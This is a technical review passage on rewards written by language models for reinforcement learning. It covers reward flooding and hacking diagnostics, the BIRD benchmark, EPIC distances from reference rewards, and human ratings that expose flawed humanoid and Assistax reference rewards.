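In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated why some rewards written by language models train agents well and others don't. They used 13 tasks. Nine are grid worlds, in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four involve simulated arms that reach for a target and bodies that run or hop. In the main experiments, a small language model, Claude Haiku, wrote the rewards.

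One recurring mistake was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. An agent that received 0.02 for each step forward learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5 per cent of the time. The other was misunderstanding the environment, for example by confusing the numbers for different actions. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer. The written bonuses need not be potential-based, so the shaping theorem doesn't protect against these problems.

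A rough calculation shows why flooding works on an agent. If finishing is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, as in the study, an agent that finishes in 30 steps, 20 of them forward, has a return of about 1.1. An agent that never finishes but moves forward on four of every five steps approaches a return of 1.6 as the episode gets longer.

To catch such faults, the researchers trained each grid-world policy for 500 episodes and applied simple rules. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, their program warned of reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the bonuses were too weak. The language model then revised its code up to three times, using the warnings, the training results and a list of common mistakes.

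In one run on a locked-door task, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key and the door was still shut. This gave the agent a reason to leave the door shut, much as the brick-stacking arm had a reason to keep holding its brick. As the language model revised the reward, the success rate in short training runs rose from 29 to 67 and then 78 per cent. Full training on the last version reached 99 per cent.

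These are the average success rates, in per cent, on five of the grid worlds:

| Task | Sparse reward only | Written once | Written and revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
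| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without bonuses. The large gains on the first two are also hard to attribute to the warnings, because the model that wrote a reward only once had not seen the list of common mistakes. With the list but no warnings, revision still reached 87.6 per cent on the locked door and 70.7 per cent in the corridor. With neither, it reached 68.6 and 11.5 per cent.

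In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the same detailed instructions to models that wrote a reward once and models that also revised it. Across two tasks and three language models, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search, which picked the better of two rewards and revised it without warnings, had higher averages than the diagnostic method on both tasks, though these differences could also be due to chance.

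The rules also raised false alarms. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the average return was around 2,000. The program therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms. Replacing the rule with one that followed the trend in returns stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the policies.

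### A common test for the methods

Many other systems now use variations of Eureka's loop, but their designers test them on different tasks, with different language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD to make them comparable. BIRD describes each of 14 published methods as a list of settings for the same loop, such as how many rewards to write and how to choose among them. Methods that share a setting also share the code for it.

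The main comparison tested six of these methods on up to 21 robot tasks from four collections. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and within each collection every method used the same learning algorithm. All but one method trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the good ones, scored highest on three of the four collections. The other methods were hard to rank against each other.

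The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped. One was to judge each reward by the policy checkpoint with the highest return under that reward rather than by the last checkpoint. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices ranked first and second overall. One of these methods never used the benchmark score during its search and relied instead on a model that judged images of the robot.

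Later rounds added less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and revision mainly changes the weights. In a separate test with a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote the rewards all at once or over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once did worst.

### Distance from the reference reward

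The BIRD paper then used EPIC to test whether revision makes a written reward more like the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with the environment. The language model never sees the reference reward. The paper took the best reward from each of five rounds and measured its distance from the reference over 1,024 transitions, with both in standard form. It did this for Eureka, the racing-game method of Ma and colleagues, RDA, and CARD, with ten searches per task.

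| Tasks | Written rewards | Random rewards | Change over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten manipulation tasks | About 0.2 for three methods, 0.3 for the racing-game method | 0.65 | Rose slightly for all four, by at most 0.06 |
| Four running, hopping, swimming and reaching tasks | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 | Between −0.10 and +0.08 |

Distances of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to correlations of 0.92 and 0.82, while a distance of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. The language model therefore wrote rewards that broadly agreed with the reference without seeing it. Most of this agreement was already present in the first round.

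Revision generally did not reduce the EPIC distance. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one and rose significantly in ten. Chance would produce at most about one significant change in each direction, so the rises are probably real, though small. On the other four tasks, the distance fell only for CARD, mainly because its first rewards for two of them were little better than random.

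*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* reports that retraining a model that computes rewards from images reduced its EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. The language models in BIRD's loop instead revised reward code to train a better policy, and a reward can do that without being close to the reference.

Surprisingly, closeness to the reference hardly predicted performance. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score within each task was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on single tasks. Eureka's results had already suggested this, since most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but still trained better policies, and a few correlated negatively and did much better. Those were plain correlations, which harmless shaping can lower.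 EPIC removes shaping before it compares two rewards, so shaping should not have inflated BIRD's distances, though it can still change how fast an agent learns and therefore its score.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The analysis included only the best reward from each round, so it doesn't show that EPIC is unable to identify a bad reward. The search had already discarded the clearest failures before anyone measured a distance. In the button-press example, the analysis would include the reward with 89 per cent success but not the one with 0 per cent.

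That leaves a narrow range of distances, which weakens any correlation. In the random environments that Skalse and colleagues tested, EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, but those pairs of rewards ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. If BIRD had the same linear relationship and the same scatter around it, but distances spread only a quarter as widely, the correlation would fall to 0.30. At a tenth of the spread, it would be 0.12, close to what the BIRD researchers found.

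The scores also had a narrow range. Published methods had already nearly reached the maximum on six of the ten manipulation tasks, so the rankings of rewards on those tasks mostly reflect small differences. Training in this analysis also stopped early based on the benchmark score, and this affected which reward counted as best in each round.

The two numbers also measure different things. EPIC compares the behaviour that two rewards encourage, and its regret bound is about optimal policies. The benchmark score measures what a standard algorithm learned in at most a million steps, or 2,000 episodes for manipulation tasks. The researchers deliberately used a modest learner, because a stronger one solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward. With limited training, a good score depends heavily on how quickly the agent can learn from a reward, which shaping changes and EPIC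 ignores. A sparse reward and a well-shaped version of it have an EPIC distance of 0, but after a million steps an agent trained on the sparse reward might have a success rate of 0 per cent and one trained on the shaped reward 89 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that all 1,024 transitions came from policies that were already good at the task. A policy trained on a flawed reward may often visit states that a competent policy never reaches, and the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues then doesn't apply.

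EPIC can miss a serious flaw when it is computed over competent runs, as the reward for walking forward shows. Over the 30-step run in the earlier calculation, the flooded reward has an EPIC distance of only 0.03 from a reward that gives 1 for finishing and nothing else. The small bonuses barely affect the correlation because the single reward of 1 dominates it. By this measure, the flooded reward is much closer to its reference than BIRD's written rewards typically are to theirs, but an agent that optimises the flooded reward will walk in circles.

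Even with better coverage, distances as large as 0.2 or 0.3 would guarantee nothing useful about regret. The bound on regret is 16KD times ‖R‖/(1 − γ), the return of an agent that earns a reward of typical size ‖R‖ at every step. Here D is the distance and K, which measures coverage, is at least 1. Even at K = 1, a distance of 0.2 gives a bound 3.2 times as large as that return, and the bound is smaller than the return only when the distance is below 0.0625.

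BIRD's results therefore show that distance from the reference is a poor way to pick the best reward among those that have already trained fairly good policies. They don't show whether EPIC could have rejected the bad candidates before training, which would save far more computation. Testing this would require measuring the distance of all eight candidates in each round, over transitions that include failed and partly trained policies.

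### Judging the behaviour by eye

The researchers also checked whether policies with high scores behaved as people wanted. Two of them rated 257 video clips of trained policies on whether the robot completed the task and, for all but the simplest simulated bodies, whether it did so naturally. The raters knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

The raters' scores for completion agreed well with the benchmark score on the manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot helps a patient with tasks such as eating and washing, and 0.26 for a humanoid robot that has to walk or crawl. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward needed for success. All nine made the robot flail its way forward, and the raters judged them unnatural.

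Reinforcement learning could itself have caused the strange behaviour, so the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

The humanoid tasks come from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). *HumanoidBench* describes walking as keeping a forward speed of about 1 metre per second without falling, where "forward" is a fixed direction in the simulated world. A robot that hops backwards in that direction meets the description. Rocking probably works because the reward is calculated separately for each step. Success requires a return of 700 over 1,000 steps, and 75 per cent of that is 525. If a perfect step earns 1, a robot needs the right posture and speed on only slightly more than half of its steps to reach 525.

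A more dangerous case came from Assistax. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they may have been too small to matter, since the penalty for a brief, violent push can be outweighed by rewards from the rest of a 1,000-step episode. The driving rewards in which many metres of progress could offset a crash had the same weakness.

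Two raters who are also authors can't represent the public, and they agreed less about naturalness (a rank correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). These limits matter for borderline cases, but much less for clear failures such as a robot that hops backwards or injures a patient.

However, people who rated the Assistax robots from video gave them higher marks than the benchmark did, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. A model that judged the same kind of images did about as well as the human raters on poor policies but much worse on the best ones. On those, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

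Human feedback during the search can still help a great deal. In the racing-game experiments, Ma and colleagues ran their system ten times with comments from a person and ten times without. All ten final agents from the runs with comments stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, compared with three of the ten from the runs without.

### The reference reward as the standard

An EPIC distance can only be as informative as the reference reward. If the two-room environment's faulty reward were used as the reference, an exact copy of it would have a distance of 0 and the correct reward a distance of 0.53. A language model that corrected the fault would appear to have made the reward much worse. Similarly, a walking reward that penalised facing backwards would be farther from the humanoid reference than one that allowed it.

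This also affects the finding that revision moved rewards slightly away from the reference. Suppose a written reward is 0.20 from the reference before revision and 0.26 after. By the triangle inequality, if the reference is more than 0.03 from the true reward, the revised reward could be closer to the true reward than the original was. Nobody has measured how far these references are from what people want, so the rise of up to 0.06 could have made the rewards worse or better.

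There is no direct evidence that it was an improvement. The EPIC analysis did not include the humanoid or Assistax tasks, where the researchers found the faulty references. On the manipulation tasks, human ratings agreed much better with the benchmark score, but that score comes from a separate test of success, not from the reference reward, so it could be right even if the reference were wrong.

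Before measuring any distance, an evaluator can use hand-written policies to check the reference reward. The evaluator can script a few unacceptable behaviours, such as hopping backwards or pressing far too hard, and compute their returns under the reference. If those returns are close to the return of a good policy, a small distance from that reference is no reason to trust a written reward.
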